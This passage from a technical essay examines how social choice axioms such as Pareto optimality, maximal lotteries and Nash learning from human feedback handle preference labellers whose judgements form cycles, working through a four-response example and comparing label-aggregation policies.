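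### The rule that Arrow's axioms single out

Brandl and Brandt apply three axioms to lotteries:

- **Pareto optimality:** if nobody prefers q to p and at least one person prefers p to q, the group prefers p.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's preferences among lotteries over some set of responses depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries.
- **Anonymity:** the rule treats everyone equally.

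Arrow showed that no rule for rankings meets such requirements. Here, the group's preferences need not be transitive, but they must come from a function φ, just as individuals' preferences do.

With at least five responses, exactly one rule satisfies all three axioms. It adds up the individual functions:

φ_group(p, q) = Σ over labellers i of φᵢ(p, q).

The proof has two main steps. With four or more responses and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, the axioms can hold only if each φᵢ takes the values 1, 0 and −1 on single responses. The axioms therefore imply the rule that ignores strength of preference. With five or more responses, Pareto optimality and independence then force the group's function to be a weighted sum with positive weights, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

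The theorem covers cyclic labellers, because the largest set of preferences it allows includes every assignment of 1, 0 and −1 to pairs of single responses. It also applies if everyone's preferences over single responses are transitive. With only four responses, adding the functions still satisfies the axioms, but other rules do too.

Addition respects Pareto optimality. If nobody prefers q to p, no φᵢ(p, q) is negative, and if someone also prefers p to q, at least one is positive. The sum is then positive, so the group prefers p. The proof does not involve a third response, so it does not need transitivity, unlike the proofs for the Borda and Copeland scores.

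If all labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the group's preferences form the same cycle. No ranking can respect all three of these unanimous preferences, but a group preference can if it doesn't have to be a ranking.

### The maximal lottery in the four-response example

For single responses, φ_group(y, z) is the majority margin, the number of labellers who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average margin. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who studied it in more detail in 1984. At least one maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find one. If the number of labellers is odd and each has a strict preference on every pair, there is exactly one maximal lottery.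 If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets a probability of 1.

The margins in the four-response example are:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For A, B and C, these margins are 3, 1 and 3, which gives

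A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7, D 0.

This lottery ties with A, B and C, and beats D by an average margin of 9/7, so it is the maximal lottery.

All three labellers prefer A to B, yet the developer would return B one time in seven. Giving B's probability to A looks like an obvious improvement. The result would be a new lottery with A at 4/7 and C at 3/7. If we draw one response from each lottery, the labellers judge the results as follows:

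| Labeller | New lottery supplies the better response | Maximal lottery supplies the better response | Both supply the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16/49 | 12/49 | 21/49 |
| 2 and 3 | 13/49 | 15/49 | 21/49 |

Labeller 1 prefers the new lottery, but labellers 2 and 3 prefer the maximal one. They prefer A to B in a direct comparison, but B does better than A against the maximal lottery. B beats C and loses to A, each with probability 3/7, while A loses to C with probability 3/7 and beats B with probability only 1/7.

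A maximal lottery is also Pareto optimal among lotteries. If someone preferred a different lottery and nobody objected to it, its average margin over the maximal lottery would be positive, which contradicts the definition of a maximal lottery.

Maximal lotteries are not guaranteed to avoid dominated responses when some labellers have cyclic preferences. Brandl and colleagues report Fishburn's result that dominated responses always have probability zero, in a setting where every voter has a ranking. They note that maximal lotteries do not require individual preferences to be transitive. Fishburn's guarantee does, because it depends on the same step as the proofs for the Borda and Copeland scores, and that step fails for labellers 2 and 3.

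*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* has a weaker form of Pareto efficiency that only compares the two responses' probabilities. This form fails too, because everyone prefers B to C but C is three times as likely as B.

Which version of Pareto optimality matters more depends on whom the developer wants to satisfy. Labellers judging the system's overall behaviour have no complaint that they all share. But a user who receives B sees only that answer, and every labeller would have preferred that user to receive A.

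### How the lottery responds to changes in support

If t labellers have labeller 1's preferences and c have those of labellers 2 and 3, A is the Condorcet winner whenever t is larger. If c is larger, the probabilities of A, B and C are in the proportions

t + c : c − t : t + c.

With 501 transitive and 499 cyclic labellers, A gets all the probability. With 499 transitive and 501 cyclic labellers, A and C get just under 50% each and B gets 0.1%. With one transitive and 999 cyclic labellers, all three get about a third. D never gets any. A single transitive labeller decided the outcome under Pareto optimality for rankings, but no longer does here.

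A small change in opinion can thus halve A's probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* gives a starker example with two responses, where the one preferred by a tiny majority gets all the probability and loses it all if the majority reverses. The paper aims to give each response a probability that reflects its share of first choices, which maximal lotteries do not guarantee. It also points out that maximal lotteries are not monotone, meaning that a response can lose probability when a voter ranks it higher.

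In the four-response example, suppose labeller 1 changes one label and now prefers C to A. The margin of C over A rises from 1 to 3, and A, B and C then get a probability of one third each. The switch to C lowers C's probability from 43% to 33% because it weakens A, which helps B, and B beats C.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards this kind of lottery. Instead of a reward model, it uses a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. The language model then plays a game against an opponent that also generates responses. Training looks for a policy π, meaning a rule for generating responses, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

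maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Halpern and colleagues explain that the solution is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite set of responses and no penalty for changing the model. With n labellers, the share who prefer y to z is 1/2 + margin/(2n), so a lottery wins at least half the time exactly when its average margin is never negative. In the four-response example, the lottery wins 50% of the time against A, B or C and 71% against D, counting identical responses as half a win.

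*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this still holds when some people are indifferent, as long as they choose at random when forced to pick. The game depends only on the proportion of labels favouring each option in a pair, so a cycle has the same effect whether it comes from individuals or from the group.

In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. The game still has a unique solution, but it is no longer the maximal lottery. Suppose the original model gives A, B, C and D equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The solution then gives A about 44% of the probability, B 20%, C 31% and D 5%, whereas the maximal lottery gives B a smaller probability and D none.

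### Comparisons with reward-based training

The *Jackpot!* paper tests both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours. With the five people from the earlier colour example, reward-based training made the model answer red almost every time, while the game-based method made it answer blue, the majority's favourite. When green was not an option, both methods chose blue. Adding green, which nobody put first, therefore changed the result of reward-based training but not of the game-based method.

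The researchers also simulated three people whose rankings are each consistent but form a cycle when combined. The game-based model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the reward-based model always gave green. This is weaker evidence than the first result because the game-based training included a bonus for varied output, and an even sample of the three colours made up 10% of each batch. The bonus and the sample both push the model towards equal probabilities, which are also the correct ones here. A cycle with unequal margins would be a better test.

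*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) compares the methods on real prompts, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and preferences estimated from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The Nash-trained model scored 60.7% against the reward-trained one, where 50% would be a tie. The scores came from a preference model, and Nash learning directly optimises such a model's output, so human judges might have found a smaller difference.

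*Jackpot!* also summarises two earlier studies of text summarisation in which game-based methods did better than reward-based training. Both studies again used a language model as the judge. None of these experiments isolates the effect of individual cycles. One of the summarisation studies found that a pairwise model predicts preferences more accurately, which could by itself explain the better results.

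There is also a theoretical argument for Nash learning, based on how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz and others for labellers who have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with a precision parameter η. When η is large, the maximal lottery has a worst-case ratio of at most about η/2 between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the chosen policy. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per labeller can guarantee a better ratio. For reward-based training without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. But these results assume that every labeller has a utility for each response, so that any cycles in their labels are noise, and therefore do not show that the maximal lottery serves people whose preferences really are cyclic.

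### The costs of randomising

Random answers are a disadvantage where users need consistency. Brandl and colleagues expect that lotteries would be highly controversial in high-stakes political elections, but find them better suited to frequent decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays. A language model is closer to the frequent case because it answers similar prompts many times, but some of those answers will be high-stakes.

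Maximal lotteries usually randomise over only a few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which, on average, fewer than four had positive probability. The voters in those simulations had rankings. Cyclic labellers can make Condorcet winners rarer, and the lottery then has to randomise more often.

A developer also needs a good pairwise preference model. Nine responses have nine rewards but 36 pairwise preferences, and the model must predict all 36 from limited labels. Pásztor and colleagues add that training against an opponent that keeps changing can make it harder to reach a stable solution.

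Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of a response can affect the lottery, however similar they are to the original, even though adding exact copies does not change the total probability of the response and its copies. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so near-copies are common.

### Letting one response answer another

Pásztor and colleagues propose a version of the game in which a leader gives a response first, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. This version does not require random responses. Without a penalty, the leader should choose the response whose worst head-to-head result is best.

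In the four-response example, the leader chooses A. Its worst result is one vote out of three, against C or D, whereas B, C and D each lose to some response by three votes to none. Under complete labelling, the leader never chooses a dominated response if an undominated one exists, because a dominated response gets no votes against the response that everyone prefers to it, while an undominated one gets at least one vote against every opponent. This argument does not require transitive labellers, but a single labeller can again decide the outcome. With 999 labellers like 2 and 3 and one like labeller 1, the leader would still choose A.

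The follower is useful when a person can reject an answer and ask for another. It responds to A with C or D, to C or D with B, and to B with A. Pásztor and colleagues consider three consistent people whose rankings form a group cycle with equal support, and calculate that a user has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite within three independent draws from the Nash solution. With the follower, three responses always include it. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the leader's answers scored 50.3% against the Nash-trained model, effectively a tie, and the follower's revised answers scored 59.4%.

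## Should the axioms bind inconsistent labellers?

In the four-response example, Pareto optimality requires labeller 1's ranking, A > B > C > D, and would still require it if 999 other people shared the labels of labellers 2 and 3. Whether a developer should comply depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make this explicit. Cycles matter differently depending on whether a label is evidence of what is good for a person, a vote on how the system should behave, or a measurement of a response's quality.

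### Labels as evidence of a person's good

Pareto optimality looks compelling as a principle about welfare, because if A is better than B for everyone, choosing B helps nobody. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, takes that principle seriously but distinguishes it from the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for them. The philosopher John Broome makes a similar complaint in *Weighing Goods* (1991), in a passage reproduced on the web page *Pareto principle*. He calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He thinks we should link preferences to what ought to happen, as democracy does, or link each person's good to the general good.

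If labels are evidence of what is good for a person, a cycle shows that at least one label is misleading, but not which one. This is because if A is better for someone than B, and B is better for them than C, then A must be better for them than C. Most philosophers accept this, although a few, such as Larry Temkin, do not.

A unanimous preference is then only as reliable as the labels it is based on. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for the nearest ranking, that each label has a 20% chance of misreporting the labeller's true ranking. The chance that labeller 1 really prefers A to B is 80%, but it is only about 35% for each of labellers 2 and 3, whose labels are cyclic. If the three true rankings are independent, the chance that all three labellers really prefer A to B is about 10%. It would be 51% if they had all given the same labels as labeller 1.

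This reading also fits most preference data poorly, because labellers usually judge responses to someone else's question. A labeller's preference between two responses about a stranger's tax return reveals little about the labeller's own welfare. The reading makes more sense when labellers compare responses to their own questions.

### Labels as votes

In what Coyne calls the authority model, labellers act as a "mini-legislature". Their labels count because of who the labellers are, whether or not the labels are accurate. Coyne says the labellers must be a random or representative sample of the population, so someone hired for agreeing with the developer would not qualify. Coyne adds that the developer probably has to consent to the labellers' authority.

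Voters do not have to be consistent. If a town held separate referendums on A against B, B against C and C against A, officials would count all three ballots from a person who voted in a cycle. Labellers 2 and 3 have the same claim to have their votes counted, so the unanimous vote for A over B should stand, even if their votes did not express their preferences. Mongin notes that a candidate can win unanimously although some voters prefer a rival, because people sometimes vote strategically. That result is legitimate under the democratic principle, even though the Pareto principle does not apply to it.

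However, labellers 2 and 3 also voted for C over A and D over A, winning both votes by two to one. Coyne describes majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements, though some philosophers doubt its authority. No ranking can respect the results on all six pairs. Pareto optimality requires overriding two majority results to keep four unanimous ones, and the best justification is that unanimous results have more support. That justification is persuasive with three labellers, where the votes are 3–0 and 2–1. But if 999 people share the labels of labellers 2 and 3, the axiom puts a 1,000–0 vote ahead of a 999–1 vote, a negligible difference in support.

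### Labels as measurements of quality

Sometimes there is a fact about which response is better, for example when labellers check the dose of a medicine. Ge and colleagues say that statistical estimation fits cases where people make noisy estimates of a common truth, while axioms may suit cases where people have different values. If labels are estimates of a common truth, the developer should use the most accurate method, even if it sometimes violates an axiom.

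Now assume that all three labellers are trying to report the same true ranking, still with a 20% error rate. The ranking A > B > C > D then has a 70% chance of being correct, and A has a 72% chance of being the best response, compared with 23% for B. A's position is much stronger than before because labeller 1's labels now help to correct the mistakes of labellers 2 and 3. When each person had a separate true ranking, labeller 1's labels were evidence only about labeller 1.

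Accuracy and Pareto optimality agree in this case, but they can conflict. If there were four labellers like labellers 2 and 3 and only one like labeller 1, the most likely true ranking would be B > C > D > A, which puts B above A even though all five labellers chose A over B.

People can also be unanimous and wrong because each has seen only part of the evidence. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, where each sees only the ball they drew. Someone who draws a white ball expects the other person did not, and so thinks the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both think the total is probably odd, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls and that the total is even. The problem disappears if the two people learn each other's answers.

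The same could happen to labellers who work separately. Suppose response A contains three errors and response B contains two. Three labellers each notice both of B's errors but only one of A's, and each notices a different one. All three prefer A, but a developer who pooled their notes would choose B.

On a related model, labellers apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Coyne places InstructGPT here because OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". A developer who uses labels this way can overrule any of them, even when all the labellers agree. Pareto optimality is then useful only as a check. If the reward model reverses a unanimous preference, the developer has a reason to look at that pair again.

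### Are cyclic preferences irrational?

If cyclic preferences were irrational, a developer might have grounds to discount them even as votes. The usual argument that they are irrational is the money pump. Labeller 2 prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. Suppose labeller 2 has A and will pay a cent to exchange a response for one they prefer. A trader can offer them C for A, then B for C, then A for B. Labeller 2 ends up with A again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the offers.

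Labeller 2 could avoid this by thinking ahead. If they had B, they would accept A, so trading C for B would eventually leave them with A. They prefer C to A, so they should keep C. They would then pay only once, provided the trader gives up after a refusal. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz later designed a money pump for people who think ahead, in which the trader keeps coming back.

Brandl and Brandt cite an objection from Fishburn, who wrote that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to "an intransitive world". Amounts of money form a ranking, and Fishburn's objection is to using that ranking to judge someone whose other preferences do not form one. The objection is only partly convincing, because Labeller 2 can compare having A with having A and three cents less, and prefer to keep the three cents. That is a single comparison, so it does not rely on transitivity.

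Brandl and Brandt add that the trader offers only two options at a time. If labeller 2 could choose any lottery over A, B and C, they could pick the one that gives each an equal chance. No other lottery beats it, so they would have no reason to pay for an exchange. This answer works well for something divisible, such as a budget that can combine several proposals. It works less well when the lottery must produce a single response, because after the draw labeller 2 has A, B or C and the trader can start offering exchanges again.

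Even a successful money pump would not show which labels a developer should change, and that choice can determine whether A or B comes first in the four-response example.

### A person as a small electorate

In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May proposed an explanation of cycles that doesn't involve mistakes. He asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner ranked first on one quality, second on another and third on the other. Seventeen students gave the cycle that results from choosing whichever partner is better on two of the three qualities. Choosing this way can produce a cycle for the same reason that majority voting among three voters can. Brandl and Brandt cite May among the critics who consider transitivity too demanding.

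The labels of labellers 2 and 3 fit this explanation. Suppose each of them considers three qualities and prefers the response that is better on at least two:

| Quality | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Tone | A > B > C > D |
| Accuracy | B > C > D > A |
| Brevity | C > D > A > B |

This produces all six of their labels. It also makes the unanimous preference for A over B less impressive, because each labeller prefers A by only two qualities to one. A is better on tone and brevity, but B is more accurate. All three qualities agree only on C over D, so if we treat the qualities as the voters, Pareto optimality requires at most that C rank above D.

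Transitive labellers can also have mixed reasons for a preference, so this view is no reason to give cyclic labellers less weight. It does suggest asking labellers about each quality separately. Conitzer and colleagues propose that labellers justify their rankings by principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate responses by each principle and then to combine the ratings.

Coyne also recommends labelling each quality separately, because different qualities may call for different uses of the labels. Labels on factual accuracy would be evidence, labels on politically controversial answers would carry authority, and the developer could decide questions of style.

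Labelling each quality separately can remove a cycle without settling which response should win. In the earlier example where labellers 2 and 3 compared accuracy and writing, they would rank the responses D > C > B > A for accuracy and A > B > C > D for writing. These rankings are each consistent but exactly opposed, so the result depends on how much weight each quality gets. Coyne acknowledges that the choice of weights remains open, and suggests asking again whether the developer, the evidence or the public should decide it.

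### Unanimity for conflicting reasons

Mongin's main objection to the Pareto principle applies even when everyone is rational. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life and would welcome that. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give the agreement no weight.

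A numerical example shows how such agreement can arise. Policy X leads to modernisation if a certain event happens and preserves tradition if it does not, while policy Y does the reverse. One person thinks the event is 80% likely and values modernisation at 1 and tradition at 0. The other thinks it is 20% likely and has the opposite values. Both give X an expected value of 0.8 and Y 0.2. But if we average their beliefs and their values, the event is 50% likely, both outcomes are worth 0.5, and the policies are equally good.

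Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can also occur when nobody is uncertain. Suppose response A contains a safety warning and a joke, and B is the same response without either. Labeller 1 likes the warning more than they dislike the joke, while labellers 2 and 3 like the joke more than they dislike the warning. All three prefer A but disagree about both features. On Mongin's view, a developer cannot endorse A for the labellers' reasons without taking a side. A developer who treats labels as votes can ignore the reasons, and Mongin does not think that spurious unanimity undermines democratic decisions. The developer could also test a response with only the warning or only the joke.

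Mongin deliberately avoids relying on irrational people in his argument, because that would make the Pareto principle too easy to reject. But he says a person's reasons for a preference include its conformity to formal principles such as transitivity. By that standard, a cyclic labeller's preference lacks one kind of support even if everyone likes A for the same features.

Preference labels usually do not record reasons, so a developer cannot tell which unanimous preferences are spurious. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. All three could call the same response more helpful while judging different qualities.

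### Is Pareto optimality still a baseline?

Ge and colleagues treat Pareto optimality as a basic requirement, and Halpern and colleagues defend it in similar terms. They do not expect perfect unanimity to be common, but say a method that violates the axiom ignores "the strongest possible consensus signal" and does worse than every standard voting rule. Both groups have in mind labellers who submit rankings.

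The comparison with voting rules does not apply to cyclic labellers, because the Borda and Copeland scores both put B above A in the four-response example. The argument from consensus applies only in part. It supports ranking A above B, B above C and C above D, because all the labellers agree on those pairs. But any ranking that does this also puts A above both C and D, and only labeller 1 prefers A to both.

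One can still argue for choosing A without combining unanimous preferences, because A is the only response with no alternative that every labeller prefers to it. As with votes, this advantage is substantial in a group of three and tiny in a group of 1,000.

Xiao and colleagues call the failure of Pareto optimality under cyclic preferences "not critical" because their majority-label method satisfies the axioms for complete profiles. But those profiles contain only transitive labellers, so the result does not address cyclic ones. A method can reasonably be excused for failing an impossible requirement, but majority labels also fail in the four-response example, where the requirement can be met.

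Xiao and colleagues also propose an axiom for methods that output probabilities. It divides labellers into groups whose preferences a Bradley-Terry model can represent, and averages the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. They prove that this is always possible for complete profiles, and suggest approximating the result with the share of labellers who rank each response first. In the four-response example, A would get one third, but the other two thirds would be undetermined because labellers 2 and 3 have no first choice.

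Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that labels always express preferences. One participant in the PluriHarms dataset gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a rating of 0 to a reworded version. If a small change of wording can have this effect, a few labellers may agree unanimously only because of how the developer phrased the task.

This is a reason to distrust unstable labels, whether or not they form a cycle. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict behaviour, and fit a person's related attitudes. Someone who follows the earlier rule for weighing accuracy against writing could pass all these tests and still have a cycle, whereas someone who tosses a coin for every label should fail a repeat test, even if their first labels happen to form a ranking.

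### Is there a rational preference underneath?

A developer who corrects a cycle may claim to be recovering what the labeller really prefers. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who similarly treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have had if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors, and they find no good reason to believe in such an agent.

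Their criticism applies to labeller 2. If labeller 2 chooses by comparing accuracy and writing, we can explain all six labels without also supposing a hidden ranking. The nearest ranking, B > C > D > A, then summarises the labels mathematically but may not describe anything labeller 2 thinks. On this view, the labellers share a preference for A over B, and correcting labeller 2's labels to fit the nearest ranking does not reveal a "true" disagreement.

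*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea of purified preferences without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A developer can see that labeller 2's preferences do not fit together without claiming anything about a hidden self. But many rankings are transitive, including A > B > C > D and B > C > D > A, so structural rationality alone cannot justify choosing one of them as the correction. The developer still needs evidence about which labels the labeller would give up, and the simplest way to get it is to show them the cycle and ask.

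Conitzer and colleagues raise the same problem for human feedback in general. They ask whether people's "true" values correspond to anything real, whether correcting feedback would remove valuable information, and whether a developer could abuse corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Abuse is a serious risk here because the developer can often predict what a correction will do. A developer could choose the nearest ranking to make B win, or exclude cyclic labellers to make A win. Committing to a policy before collecting the labels would make such abuse harder.

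### Who gains influence under each policy

The table compares four policies for the four-response example. The overridden labels are the original labels that the required ranking contradicts.

| Policy | Required ranking | Labeller 1's labels overridden | Overridden labels for each of labellers 2 and 3 | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the axioms to the original labels | A > B > C > D | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Labeller 1 |
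| Apply them to the nearest rankings | B > C > D > A | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | Labellers 2 and 3, and the developer |
| Exclude cyclic labellers | A > B > C > D | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Labeller 1 |
| Exempt pairs that lie on anyone's cycle | None | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | The developer |

When the axioms apply to the original labels, labeller 1 has even more power than the table shows. If labellers 2 and 3 keep their labels, labeller 1 can make any of the four responses the required winner by submitting the right ranking. For example, D > A > B > C would make D the required winner, because the other two labellers also prefer D to A, A to B, and B to C. D would win even though they both prefer B and C to D. Of the 24 rankings labeller 1 could submit, five would become the required ranking in full.

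Labellers 2 and 3 have a different power, which is to remove a requirement. If either reversed only their label for A over B, that preference would no longer be unanimous and B could come first. Neither can add a requirement alone, because labeller 1 disagrees with the other cyclic labeller on every pair that is not already unanimous.

Labeller 1 could have this power without having real preferences. If labeller 1 tossed a coin for every pair, there would be a 17% chance that Pareto optimality required one complete ranking and a 23% chance that no ranking satisfied it. A developer who intends to enforce the axiom therefore has good reason to test the consistent labellers too, for example by repeating some questions.

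Correcting the labels shifts power from labeller 1 to labellers 2 and 3. Once labellers 2 and 3 both have the ranking B > C > D > A, they form a majority on every pair, so pairwise majority consistency requires their ranking whatever labeller 1 submits. But they gain this power only after the developer reverses their shared judgement that A is better than B. The developer gains power too, since a different correction could have put A first.

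Excluding labellers 2 and 3 gives the same ranking as using the original labels, but it ignores the labels of two of the three people. Neither can now block a requirement by changing a label, unless the change also removes their cycles. Labeller 1 can now impose any of the 24 rankings. Exclusion may also favour one side of a dispute. In PluriHarms, the less consistent participants gave lower harm ratings on average, so removing them would tend to make the merged judgements stricter.

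The policies also affect what majority consistency requires. Suppose that two of five labellers put A first, one puts B first, and two cyclic labellers have no first choice. With the original labels, A has two first places out of five and is not a majority winner. If the developer excludes the cyclic labellers, A has two out of three and must come first. Keeping cyclic labellers in the total makes it harder for the other labellers to form a majority, even though the cyclic labellers do not support a rival.

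A developer could compromise by exempting only the pairs on someone's cycle, which keeps everyone's labels and enforces the axiom where nobody is inconsistent. In the example, this exemption leaves no requirement, because every unanimous pair lies on a cycle of labellers 2 and 3. If the developer considers only cycles of length three, C must still rank above D. The merging method determines the rest of the ranking, and ordinary reward fitting puts B first.

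The exemption also lets one person remove everyone else's protection. If 999 people shared labeller 1's ranking and one had labeller 2's labels, all 1,000 would prefer A to B, but the developer could still rank B above A. Heitzig's version of the axiom avoids this by exempting only pairs on a cycle that all labellers share. A single transitive labeller rules out such a cycle, so in the four-response example his version requires A > B > C > D and lets labeller 1 determine the whole ranking.
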